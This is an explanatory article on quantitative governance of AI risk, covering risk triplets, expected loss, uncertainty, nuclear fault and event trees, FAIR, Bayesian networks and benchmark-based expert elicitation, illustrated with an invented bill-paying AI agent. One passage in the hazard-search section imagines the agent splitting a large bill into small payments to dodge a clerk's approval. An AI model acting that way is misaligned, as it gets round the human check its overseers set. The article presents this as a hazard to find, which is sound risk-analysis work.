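# Quantitative Governance of AI Risk

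## What quantitative governance means and the concepts it uses

Quantitative governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is oversight in which an organisation estimates the risk from an AI system, compares the estimate with a stated limit, and then takes the action it chose for that result in advance. The organisation may be a company that uses AI in its business, a developer that builds AI models, or a regulator. Most of the methods are older than the AI systems they are now applied to. Banks, insurers, nuclear engineers and aircraft makers have quantified losses and accidents for decades, and in some of these industries regulation requires it.

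Quantitative governance is a repeating process. Analysts first describe a risk scenario, which is a specific chain of events from a cause to a harm. They estimate how often the whole chain will occur and how much damage it will do, then compare that estimate with the limit. If the estimate is higher, the organisation takes the agreed action, such as adding a safeguard, restricting the system or switching it off. Somebody then has to monitor what happens and correct the estimate. AI risk estimates need correcting often because a new model arrives every few months and can make earlier calculations obsolete, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025).

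A simple invented example shows the cycle. A company lets an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself through other software, pay its suppliers' bills. The agent makes 200,000 payments a year. One payment in 20,000 goes to the wrong account or is for the wrong amount, and nobody catches it in time. That makes 10 losses a year, averaging $5,000 each, for an expected annual loss of $50,000. Management has set a limit of $75,000 on the expected annual loss, above which a clerk must approve every large payment. Because the estimate is below the limit, the agent continues to pay bills without this approval. Staff keep counting the errors, and if the estimate rises above 15 losses a year at the same average cost, the clerk starts approving large payments.

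Management has to choose the limit, and the consequence of exceeding it, before it sees the estimate. Otherwise it could always set the limit just above the estimate.

### Where the term comes from, and what others call the practice

The phrase "quantitative governance" is much rarer than the practice. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, used it in a post previewing a session scheduled for its May 2026 North America conference. The session's premise is that organisations don't need a new doctrine for AI because three existing disciplines together cover most of the job. These are operational risk management, which deals with losses from failed processes, people and systems; model validation, which independently checks the calculations a business relies on; and quantitative analysis, which supplies the numbers.

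The post's argument depends on separating losses from their causes. Since the Basel II rules, banks have had standard categories for the kinds of loss that AI brings, such as fraud, business disruption, trouble with regulators and a damaged reputation. The causes are new, and the session lists 13, including hallucinations (fluent but false output), model drift (changes in a system's performance over time) and anthropomorphism (users treating a machine as though it were a person). Tracing each cause to a familiar loss gives a company scenarios that can be "prioritized, tested and governed".

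Interest in this approach among auditors and risk managers goes beyond one conference session. *Operational and Model Risk Approaches to AI Governance* (Freund, 2026), published in ISACA's journal, combines operational risk and model risk management. Freund begins by observing that many organisations that once experimented with AI now depend on it. For its 2027 conference, ISACA lists a session on the risk of AI agents that uses FAIR-CAM, a cybersecurity method for estimating how much safeguards reduce losses.

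Other sources usually call this work "quantitative risk assessment" or "risk modelling". *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) uses the first name and argues that doing such an assessment well requires a full list of the kinds of scenario to assess. It proposes nine domains of threat and links the technical weaknesses in each to types of business loss. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) use the second name, which they define as combining two activities, building scenarios and estimating the likelihood and harm of each. They argue that estimates made without scenarios leave hidden gaps, and that people need estimates as well as scenarios to weigh a risk against the cost of reducing it.

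Touzet and colleagues also outline the part of the cycle that the conference post leaves out. They propose that developers model the risk, independent experts audit the model, and regulators compare the result with a preset threshold of tolerable risk. This comparison turns an estimate into governance. Without this comparison, a company that calculates its $50,000 figure has assessed its risk but doesn't have to change the agent, however high the figure is.

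### Three questions about risk

People use the word "risk" in several senses. Some economists mean variability, and in finance it can mean uncertainty about the return on an investment. Safety engineers mean something closer to the ordinary sense. Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick gave the usual definition in 1981, when they broke risk into three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Touzet and colleagues adopt this definition for AI, where it covers events that AI causes or makes worse.

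An answer to the three questions is a set of triplets, which analysts write as

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

where each s is a scenario, p its likelihood and x its consequence. The payment agent has one triplet so far: an uncaught wrong payment, 10 times a year, at $5,000. A fuller analysis would add others, such as a fraudster who feeds the agent forged invoices.

Likelihood can be expressed as a frequency or a probability, and confusing the two causes mistakes. A frequency is a count per period and can be any size, like the agent's 10 errors a year. A probability lies between 0 and 1 and needs a stated period. If the agent's errors arrive independently at 10 a year, the probability of at least one error is about 17 percent in a given week and very close to 1 in a year. Frequency is more informative for events that happen often, while a probability per year is easier to grasp for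 events that should never happen in the life of a company. For such rare events, the yearly frequency and probability are almost equal.

Severity is the size of the harm when the event occurs. Multiplying frequency by average severity, and adding up over the scenarios, gives the expected loss:

expected loss = f₁ × x₁ + f₂ × x₂ + …

For the agent this is 10 × $5,000, or $50,000 a year. Because the figure is in dollars, it can be compared directly with other items in a budget. A safeguard that costs $20,000 a year and stops half the errors saves $25,000 a year, so it is worth buying by a margin of $5,000.

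The expected loss also leaves out how losses are distributed. Another system might never make small mistakes but have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $50 million. Its expected loss is also $50,000 a year. The first company will lose about that much in most years and hardly notice, while the second will almost certainly lose nothing this year but could be put out of business if it's unlucky. Analysts call the part of a risk that comes from rare, very large losses tail risk. An average describes tail risk badly, which is a reason to keep the triplets and not just their total.

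### Chance variation and lack of knowledge

Even if the company knew the error rate perfectly, it could not predict exactly how many errors the agent will make next year. If the true average is 10 a year and errors are independent, the standard formula for such counts (the Poisson distribution) implies that the count will be exactly 10 in about one year in eight, and between 5 and 15 in about 92 years out of 100. Risk analysts call this aleatory uncertainty, and more research into the agent does not reduce it.

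Management has to decide whether its $75,000 limit applies to each year's actual losses or to the estimated average. If it applies to actual losses, management will sometimes bring in the clerk unnecessarily, because an agent that has not changed will still make more than 15 errors in about one year in twenty by chance. If it applies to the estimated average, management has to decide how many bad months to accept before revising the estimate. The errors also may not be independent. One change in the layout of a big supplier's invoices could produce thirty wrong payments in an afternoon, and the range of 5 to 15 would then be of little use.

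The other kind of uncertainty, which analysts call epistemic, is ignorance. Suppose the figure of 1 in 20,000 came from an audit of 20,000 past payments that found one error. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate would then run from about 1 in 790,000 payments to 1 in 3,600, which puts the expected loss anywhere from about $1,300 to about $280,000 a year. The limit of $75,000 lies inside that range, so the audit doesn't settle whether the agent is within the limit. More evidence narrows the range, but slowly. A full year's record of 200,000 payments with 10 errors would narrow it to between roughly $24,000 and $92,000.

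For advanced AI, ignorance is by far the larger problem. Touzet and colleagues give several reasons for it. There is little historical data, and developers hold information that outside researchers cannot get. Above all, developers train these systems on data rather than assembling them, as an aircraft maker would, from parts whose function they understand, so they have no blueprint from which to predict behaviour. Laboratory results also may not hold where people actually use the system. Touzet and colleagues expect this uncertainty to last as long as developers keep building AI this way.

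An honest estimate therefore comes with a range, and the reader needs to know whether that range reflects chance variation or ignorance. A company can hold money in reserve against chance variation, but a reserve works less well against ignorance because nobody knows how big it should be. In that case, it is often better to find out more.

### Ratings, compliance scores and tests of ability

Much of the work organisations now do on AI risk includes no estimate of harm. The most common form is the qualitative rating, in which a committee calls a risk low, medium or high. Touzet and colleagues accept that such ratings have a place where measurement is not feasible. They also describe an intermediate form that attaches numbers to the categories, as the British government's National Risk Register does when it plots dangers on a matrix of likelihood and impact. A committee that rates the payment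 agent a "medium" risk cannot tell from the rating whether a $20,000 safeguard is worth buying, or whether four medium risks make a high one. Two members may also agree on the word while one has $10,000 of harm in mind and the other $500,000.

A compliance score measures the share of required procedures that an organisation has in place. Suppose the company has carried out 46 of 50 items on a checklist and scores 92 percent. The score would be the same whether the four missing items were trivial or included the check that catches wrong payments. It may be good evidence of diligence, and a regulator may reasonably ask for it, but no calculation can convert it into dollars or injuries.

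Tests of what an AI model can do are the most sophisticated of these measures and the easiest to mistake for a measure of risk. Several leading developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which extra safeguards apply. Touzet and colleagues found that published attempts to estimate risk from advanced AI mostly stop at such tests. They object that a capability score is an input to a risk model, while decision-makers need the output. A hacking test does not measure who would use the model to attack, whom they would attack, or what defences they would meet. Leaving these out can make a risk estimate too high or too low. As AI Frontiers notes, a developer who ignores what a malicious user stands to gain may underestimate the likelihood of harm, and one who ignores practical obstacles may expect the harm to be larger and sooner than it will be.

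Risk can even rise as ability improves. Suppose a new version of the payment agent halves the rate of uncaught errors to 1 in 40,000 payments. The company then closes its old accounts department and routes 800,000 payments a year through the agent. It can now expect 20 uncaught errors and a loss of $100,000 a year, which is twice the previous estimate and over the limit.

### Whose losses count

The $50,000 counts only the company's own losses. A wrong payment can also hurt others, such as a small supplier who has to borrow while waiting a month to be paid. If each error costs a supplier $2,000, outsiders lose $20,000 a year, and none of it appears in the company's figure unless the suppliers sue or take their business elsewhere. The company's loss can also be larger than society's. If the wrong recipient keeps the $5,000, the company has lost it, but society as a whole has not, because the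 money has only changed hands.

As a commentary in AI Frontiers observes, most risk management methods were developed to protect a particular person or firm, but some of the most serious AI risks fall on people outside the business. If a terrorist used an AI system to develop a biological weapon, the system's developer would bear very little of the harm. Economists call such harms externalities. The commentary suggests borrowing from environmental risk assessment, which regularly deals with externalities and weighs damage to health, nature and the economy together.

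This limits how far the argument from familiar losses can go. The ISACA post is persuasive about the losses AI can cause the company that uses it. But fraud, disruption, regulatory trouble and lost reputation are all losses to the company, and they reflect harm to the public only if it leads to a fine, a lawsuit or bad press. Counting only these losses leaves out a modest part of the risk from the payment agent and nearly all of the risk from a model that could help to cause mass deaths.

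ISO 31000, a widely used international standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which suits an organisation looking after its own goals. For advanced AI, Touzet and colleagues instead use the definition in an older safety standard, which is based on the probability and severity of harm, whoever suffers it. A company may decide how much of its own money to risk, but the researchers leave it to policymakers and democratic deliberation to determine how much risk to society is tolerable.

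## Breaking an AI risk into a scenario whose parts can be estimated

The worry that criminals will use AI to steal more money is reasonable but too vague to quantify. An analyst first has to specify who is stealing from whom, which steps have to succeed, and what a theft would cost. There may then be evidence for some of the steps, even if the whole sequence has never happened. Nuclear engineers learned to work this way in the 1970s, and AI risk analysts now borrow heavily from their methods.

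### The Reactor Safety Study

At the start of the 1970s, engineers had no record of a large commercial reactor's fuel overheating and melting, an accident called a core melt. A 1957 American government study had estimated how much damage a big accident could do, but experts did not then think it was possible to estimate the probability. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, led a team that set out to calculate it from the recorded failure rates of valves, pumps and other components. Stephen Hanauer, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, liked the idea but wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's history *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

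The team published the Reactor Safety Study in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of two kinds of diagram, the event tree and the fault tree. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and works forward. It branches according to what happens next, such as whether the emergency cooling starts and whether the building holds in the radiation, and each route through the tree ends in an outcome. A fault tree starts from a failure, such as "the emergency cooling does not start", and works backward to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

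The causes in a fault tree meet at gates. If either of two pumps can cool the reactor, both must fail before cooling is lost, so their failures meet at an AND gate. If a pump needs both electricity and water, losing either one stops it, so these losses meet at an OR gate. By combining component failures in this way, Rasmussen's team put the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. They allowed for an error of a factor of five either way, from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000.

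After fierce criticism, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over responsibility for reactor safety, asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. But they found the margins of error "greatly understated", and they couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low.

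A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama helps to explain why Rasmussen's team could have underestimated or overestimated the risk. The fire damaged cables that served several safety systems, and the team had dealt poorly with common causes, which make many components fail together. But the plant's operators improvised and prevented a melt, and the team had no way to account for human adaptability. The team had also studied only two reactors in detail before applying the results to 98 others. One of the two had an automatic pump shutdown that cut the calculated probability of a melt after one type of fault by a factor of ten, but many reactors lacked this feature.

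In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that its peer review had been inadequate. Reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, were more favorable. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which draws on them, argues that the study's numbers were probably pessimistic and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

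The trees were more useful than the headline number. Rasmussen's team had found that human error and small coolant leaks contributed a lot to the risk, and Lewis and his group complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. Six months later, a small loss of coolant and a series of operator mistakes partly melted a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident supported the team's account of how accidents happen, though one accident cannot confirm a figure of 1 in 20,000. Such analyses, called probabilistic risk assessments, later became standard for American nuclear plants.

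### A small tree with numbers

The company whose AI agent pays its suppliers' bills can use the same logic on fraud. In its scenario, a criminal forges an invoice from a real supplier, the agent pays it, and nobody gets the money back. The invoice can reach the agent through an email inbox or through a website for suppliers. Suppose that a forgery gets past the inbox's filters 30 percent of the time and past the website's checks 10 percent of the time, and that the criminal always tries both. The two formulas are:

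AND (every step must succeed): P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

OR (any one is enough): P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)

The OR formula subtracts the probability that every route fails from 1. Here that is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.37. Adding 0.3 and 0.1 would give 0.40, which is too high because it double-counts the 3 percent of cases in which both routes work.

Suppose next that the agent pays 20 percent of the forged invoices it receives and that staff miss half of all forgeries when they review the day's payments. The criminal must get past the filters, the agent and the staff, so the probability of success is 0.37 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.037, or about 1 in 27.

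Even with invented numbers, the tree helps compare safeguards. Closing the supplier website would lower the first figure only from 0.37 to 0.30, because the inbox would still be open. Halving the share of forgeries that the agent pays would halve the result.

The OR formula holds if the routes succeed or fail independently. The AND formula holds in general only if each probability is estimated given that the earlier steps have succeeded, which is not quite true of the figure for the staff.

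### From a probability to a yearly loss

Estimating risk from a success rate per attempt also requires the number of attempts and the loss from each success. Cybersecurity analysts often add these with Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which Jackson and colleagues call the most mature attempt to quantify cyber risk the way an insurer would. FAIR divides a loss into threat event frequency, vulnerability and loss magnitude. "Vulnerability" here means the probability that an attempt ends in a loss, not a software flaw, so for the payment agent it is the 0.037 from the tree.

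If criminals try 40 times a year and each successful fraud costs $20,000, then:

40 × 0.037 × $20,000 = $29,600 a year

The agent's ordinary mistakes already had an expected cost of $50,000 a year. The two scenarios together bring the expected cost to $79,600 a year, which is over management's limit of $75,000, so a clerk now has to approve every large payment.

FAIR analysts enter a range for each factor and run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value from each range, calculates the loss, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of possible losses.

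FAIR's designers built it for human attackers whose habits change slowly. As Jackson and colleagues point out, it lacks the causal structure to trace how a particular AI ability helps with a particular kind of attack. If a new AI model made forgeries more convincing, the company could raise its vulnerability estimate, but FAIR alone would not show which step of the attack had become easier.

### Choosing from 560 combinations

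In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe how to build scenarios that show AI's effect on each part. They developed the method on cyberattacks and think it should also work for biological and chemical weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. They make no such claim for slow, diffuse harms such as job losses.

They first describe each possible scenario by its actor, its target and its vector (the type of attack). For cyberattacks, they take all three from existing lists. The actors come from a five-level scale by RAND, a research organisation, that runs from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The targets are sectors of critical infrastructure, such as healthcare and finance, from American and British government lists. The vectors come from a study of real attempts to use AI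 in attacks. Combining the three lists gives 560 possibilities, far too many to model in detail.

To shorten the list, Murray and colleagues drop unrealistic combinations, such as an amateur attacking a well-guarded defence target, and favour those that have been common in the past. They then check that the remaining scenarios cover the main ways AI could help an attacker: adding skill, allowing more attacks, or making a new kind of attack possible. Cybersecurity experts review the choice. Choosing scenarios first has an advantage over starting with the available data, because Touzet and colleagues found that existing estimates for AI tend to cover what is easy to measure rather than what matters most.

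The preference for past patterns is harder to defend. AI might bring new actors, targets and methods all at once, and a list based on history will tend to leave such cases out. Murray and colleagues admit this bias but argue that new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over their twelve-month horizon. That may well be right for ordinary cybercrime, but the argument is weaker when applied to catastrophic harm, where the most important event may have no precedent.

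### Four factors

For each scenario that survives, the researchers estimate four quantities:

harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

This section splits FAIR's event frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes, because AI can change each separately. The 40 attempts on the payment agent might come from eight criminals who try five times each. If AI tools draw in four more criminals and allow all twelve to try ten times each, the company will face 120 attempts, and its expected loss from fraud will triple even though the forgeries are no better than before.

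Murray and colleagues estimate the factors first without AI, which gives the baseline risk, and then with it. The difference between the two risks is the uplift. They base the estimates on incident records, AI test scores and expert judgement. If the danger is that an AI system escapes control, there is no version of the scenario without AI, so the comparison works differently.

The probability of success usually covers the most detail, so they divide it further, working backward from the harm as in a fault tree. They keep splitting until an expert could reasonably estimate each step. They also leave out any step the attacker could succeed without. Suppose the fraud scenario included the step "the criminal knows the supplier's usual prices", with a probability of 0.8. Knowing the prices would help, but a criminal can succeed without it, so multiplying by 0.8 would wrongly cut the estimate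 by a fifth.

Besides AND and OR, they use a gate called CHOICE, for cases where taking one route rules out the others. A criminal may avoid sending the same forgery by both routes because the duplicate would expose the fraud. If criminals choose the inbox 60% of the time and the website otherwise, the probability of reaching the agent is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.22. With the OR gate it was 0.37, so the structure of the tree can affect the result as much as the numbers in it.

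### Searching for hazards from the system outward

Unlike Murray and colleagues, who start from known attackers and targets, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the AI system and ask what harm could follow from each of its features. They sort these features into capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances (the access and surroundings that let a system act, such as an internet connection). A fourth category, impact domains, covers the people, institutions and parts of nature that could be harmed.

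Assessors use several techniques to go through the categories. In bottleneck analysis, they imagine one feature at its highest plausible level, keep the rest fixed, and ask which new harms become possible. For the payment agent, they might suppose that it could add new suppliers as well as pay existing ones. They look separately for harms from incompetence, such as paying the same bill twice, and harms from competence, such as when an agent with orders to pay on time splits a large bill into small payments to avoid waiting for the clerk. The second harm requires two features together, knowledge of the approval rule and the power to split payments. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors examine features in pairs to find such cases.

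After finding a hazard, assessors trace the path to harm forward from the system and backward from the damage, as Rasmussen's team did. Wisakanto and colleagues estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, each covering roughly a factor of ten, reasoning that events without a history don't support finer estimates. Murray and colleagues describe the likelihood as the product of three probabilities: that the AI system has the capability, that someone misuses the capability if it exists, and that harm follows if they do. Assessors then combine the likelihood and severity bands into one of ten risk levels.

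The bands show how uncertain the estimates are, but they are too wide for some decisions. A band from $10,000 to $100,000 would contain both the payment agent's expected loss of $79,600 and the limit of $75,000, so management could not tell whether to bring in the clerk. Multiplying probabilities can also widen the uncertainty quickly. If each of three probabilities could lie anywhere in a tenfold range, their product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range, although the extremes would be unlikely.

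Wisakanto and colleagues accept this loss of precision in exchange for breadth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Murray and colleagues reply that a broad search can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. The two methods look more like successive stages than alternatives, because a broad search is good at finding overlooked hazards and a detailed model is better for deciding whether a particular safeguard is worth its cost.

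### When one step depends on another

The payment tree treated the agent and the staff as independent barriers, but a forgery good enough to fool one is more likely to fool the other. Suppose that half of all forgeries are convincing and half are crude. The agent pays 35 percent of the convincing ones and 5 percent of the crude ones, while staff miss 80 percent and 20 percent. The averages are the same as before, 20 percent for the agent and 50 percent for the staff. But the forgeries that get past the agent are mostly convincing, so staff miss 72.5 percent of them. A forgery therefore has a 14.5 percent chance of passing both barriers, not the 10 percent given by multiplying the averages.

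A Bayesian network represents this kind of dependence as a diagram. Each node stands for an event or condition, and arrows run from causes to effects. Each node also has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its direct causes. Here, a node for the quality of the forgery would have arrows to "agent pays" and "staff miss it".

Analysts can also use the network to reason backward from evidence. Before anyone knows how the agent handled a forged invoice, there is a 50 percent chance that the forgery is convincing. If the invoice got past the agent, that chance rises to 87.5 percent, and the estimate for the staff changes accordingly. Analysts can add test results and incident reports in the same way, which Jackson and colleagues consider one of the main attractions of Bayesian networks for AI.

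However, the tables grow quickly as causes are added. A node with three yes-or-no causes needs 8 rows and one with ten needs 1,024, and someone has to estimate a probability for each row. Jackson and colleagues note that even counting only pairs, five quantities have 10 possible correlations and ten have 45. Most current AI risk models assume the quantities are independent. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified, because AI abilities tend to improve together and a model that helps with one step of an attack probably helps with others.

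Changes over time are also difficult to model. The arrows in a standard network cannot form a loop, so the network cannot directly show criminals changing their methods after the company improves its checks, and the company then responding. Analysts can add time steps, which requires many more estimates, or rebuild the model often.

Murray and colleagues use a Bayesian network as their framework, containing small fault and event trees, but so far they have left out many of the dependencies it could represent to keep the calculation manageable. For example, they do not link an attack's probability of success to the number of actors, although they expect easier attacks to attract more actors.

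### How much detail is useful

An expert can more easily estimate how often staff miss a forged invoice than how often fraud succeeds overall. Narrow steps like this one are also easier to match with a particular test of an AI model, and they show where an attack is most likely to fail. These are good reasons to divide a scenario finely, as Murray and colleagues do for the probability of success.

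A tree can also underestimate a risk by leaving out ways it could happen. Suppose the company asks an experienced fraud investigator how often forgeries reach systems like its agent, and she says 45 percent, compared with the tree's 37 percent. She may be mistaken, but she may also be thinking of routes that the tree omits, such as a dishonest employee who enters the invoice directly. Any route that analysts forget to list counts as impossible in the tree, but an overall estimate can include it without anyone having to name it.

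The standard way to account for missing routes in a Bayesian network is a leak term, the probability that the event happens through some route not in the model. A leak of about 13 percent would raise the result of the company's tree to the investigator's figure. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't included every path, but set the leak to zero for simplicity. This makes their estimates too low wherever a real path is missing, though nobody knows by how much.

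Experts who estimate small steps may also picture different attacks. One might assume a careful criminal who sends a single invoice, and another a gang that sends hundreds. Each estimate could be sensible, but multiplying them would give a result that describes no real fraud. For this reason, Murray and colleagues stop splitting a step into smaller ones when good data exist on its overall result but not on the mechanisms behind it.

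Jackson and colleagues organised a workshop of 22 experts, who were more sceptical. They doubted that the available data justified very detailed models, which can give "a false sense of accuracy" when the results depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions. Murray and Wisakanto co-authored the workshop paper, so these doubts come partly from people who build the models. A practical check is to estimate a step both as a whole and from its parts. A large gap between the two estimates, like the one between the investigator's and the tree's, is a reason to look for a missing route before adding more detail.

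### The scenarios nobody wrote down

Whole scenarios can be missing too. Lewis and colleagues thought that fault and event trees could not, even in principle, be complete, and that analysts should instead show that whatever they left out was small. They counted an omission from the Reactor Safety Study as significant if it would at least double the overall risk, and nobody had found one in the three years since the study was published. Some of the group were also reassured by several hundred reactor-years of operation, in which early signs of a serious accident the study had missed might have begun to appear. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up, and one member, Frank von Hippel, questioned whether anyone could have such confidence about a system as complex as a reactor.

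AI offers much less of this reassurance, because developers replace models long before the models have built up a comparable record. Jackson and colleagues add that there is no objective test of whether a set of scenarios is large enough, even in cybersecurity, which has better lists of threats than most fields. Murray and colleagues say their method is designed to map all possible scenarios, but concede that they had to give up breadth for depth and cannot offer a figure for total risk.

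Leaving scenarios out can only lower the estimate of total risk, because each scenario adds a loss of zero or more. The workshop participants therefore regarded many current estimates as lower bounds, though the size of the error is harder to predict than its direction. An estimate is a lower bound only if analysts have not overestimated the scenarios they included or counted the same loss twice. But an incomplete estimate of uplift could be wrong in either direction, because a missing scenario could be one in which AI helps defenders and reduces losses.

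A lower bound is still useful for ranking the scenarios in the model, and if it exceeds a limit, the true risk does too. But the true risk may still be above the limit when the lower bound is below it. The payment agent's first estimate was well within the limit, and adding just one more scenario raised the estimate above it.

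## Estimating the parts from incident data, AI tests and expert judgement

Once analysts have divided a scenario into parts, they need a number for each part. Sometimes they can take it from records of past incidents. To estimate what AI will change, they usually also need tests of AI systems and experts who can judge what the test results mean outside the laboratory.

Estimating the cost of recovering from a ransomware attack requires incident data, AI tests and expert judgement. Ransomware attackers lock a company's files and demand money to unlock them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack for SaferAI, a research organisation, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. In one model, gangs of about ten people attack businesses with 75 to 250 employees, copying the data before encrypting it so that they can also threaten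 to publish it. The damage from each successful attack is the ransom plus the cost of recovery, which covers downtime, staff time, equipment and lost business.

### What past attacks cost

Murray and colleagues began with a 2025 survey by Sophos, a security company, in which businesses with 100 to 250 employees reported an average recovery cost of $638,000. The researchers rounded this to $650,000 for their best estimate. They set the low estimate at $300,000 and the high one at $1.5 million, partly because the average across companies of all sizes had been nearly twice as high a year earlier. Even this relatively good source may overstate the cost of an ordinary attack, because Sophos asked each company about its most significant one.

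Other inputs were harder to find. Two firms that track ransom payments put the share of victims who pay at about 30 percent, while a Sophos survey put it at 56 percent. With an average payment of $550,000, the expected ransom per attack is $165,000 at the lower rate and $308,000 at the higher one. The researchers chose 30 percent, partly because several sources reported that fewer victims were paying.

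Nobody publishes a count of criminal gangs, so the researchers estimated the number of relevant ones. They assumed that 700 groups and individuals rent ransomware from its developers and that about 200 of these are gangs of the right size and skill. They then assumed that 40 percent of these gangs attack businesses of this size, that 40 percent of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 percent of the gangs that do both break in through flaws in software exposed to the internet. This leaves about ten gangs. More cautious and more generous assumptions gave a range from 1 to 40.

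Criminals reveal little about their attacks, and what they do reveal is mostly about the successful ones. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and they can't report attacks they never noticed. Analysts can therefore count some successful attacks but rarely know how many attempts failed, which they need to calculate a success rate. Records of AI's role in attacks are worse. Jackson and colleagues note that incident reports often omit which tools the attackers used, and that the common databases of software flaws don't usually record whether AI helped to exploit them.

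The baseline will also become harder to measure. Murray and colleagues drew mostly on data from the previous two or three years, which they thought came before criminals had widely adopted AI. As criminals use AI in less obvious ways, new incident data will no longer describe a world without it, and the old data will go out of date.

The researchers had some ways to catch large mistakes. For example, their figures implied that if all ransomware criminals earned about as much as these gangs, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year, compared with a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. This suggests the figures are roughly the right size, though the check reuses the assumption of 700 groups and individuals.

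A cybersecurity expert also reviewed each baseline. To test whether reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model, along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer, and he might have missed smaller errors. Reviewers who start from a finished model may also stay too close to its numbers.

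### Key risk indicators

Past incidents can supply a baseline, but they can't show how a new AI model will affect it. For that, analysts use key risk indicators, measurable quantities that give indirect evidence about a risk. The company whose AI agent pays its suppliers' bills could use any of the four main kinds to study forged invoices.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that every AI system attempts under the same rules. The company could test agents on 100 forged invoices, ranked from crude to convincing. In red-teaming, experts try to make a particular system fail, perhaps by designing forgeries to fool this agent. An uplift study compares people working with and without AI. Researchers might ask two groups of volunteers to forge invoices and give only one group an AI tool. Incident reports would cover the forgeries that the agent had paid.

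An uplift study comes closest to measuring what the analyst wants to know, but it is expensive and sometimes impossible. For example, researchers can't recruit a state's best hackers and have them spy on a weapons maker, half with AI and half without. Red-teaming and uplift studies also apply to a particular AI system and become outdated when developers replace it. Benchmarks are cheaper and easy to repeat, which is why Murray and colleagues used them, but they require a longer inference from the test to the harm.

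AI test results are especially indirect evidence of real-world risk in biology. Experts cited by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) pointed to uncertain data, variation between environments, and tacit knowledge, the laboratory skill that people learn by practice and struggle to write down. An AI model could answer written questions about an experiment very well and still be of limited help to someone whose cell cultures keep dying.

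For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues considered about two dozen benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. They rejected the rest, often because the questions were multiple-choice or another AI marked the answers. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, with difficulty measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.

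The researchers matched each part of the scenario to one of the two benchmarks. They matched recovery cost to Cybench because it includes cryptography puzzles and the quality of the encryption affects how hard it is to recover the files, but this connection is weak. Neither benchmark fits ransom negotiation well, and the researchers had no suitable test of an AI's ability to deceive people.

They also had to turn each score into a position on a scale of difficulty, which was awkward because AI systems can fail easy tasks and solve harder ones. The best system they found for BountyBench had solved five tasks at the hardest setting, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47 from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the researchers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. This practical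 compromise credited the system with easy tasks it had failed and ignored three hard ones it had solved.

### What the experts are asked to estimate

No data link a Cybench score to the cost of recovering from ransomware, so experts have to estimate the connection. The researchers ask them to imagine that criminals have full access to an AI that solves a certain task more than nine times out of ten, solves every easier task too, and usually fails at harder ones. The experts then estimate what recovery would cost, or another part of the scenario, such as how likely a gang would be to get into the company's network.

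Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) first tried this approach in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, using one test and one part of a scenario. The later study used five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. Once experts have given answers for all five, analysts can estimate the risk from a new AI model by looking up the answer for the hardest task it can solve, without consulting the experts again.

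The experts are supposed to consider what else an AI that can do the task could probably do, and whether that would matter. Some argued that a more capable AI would raise recovery costs by helping criminals spread further through the network and find more valuable data. Others replied that small businesses rarely divide their networks into separate zones, so a criminal with high-level access can already reach nearly everything and AI would add little.

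The researchers collected the answers using the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). It's a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates in several rounds and can revise them after learning what the others think.

In the first round, each expert studies the evidence and answers alone, so that a confident colleague can't influence the others' first answers. Each answer has four numbers: a best guess, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between them. For recovery cost, an expert might give a best guess of $800,000 and be 80 percent confident that the true cost is between $400,000 and $2 million. Experts choose their own confidence level instead of having to supply a 90 percent range, which is meant to make them less overconfident.

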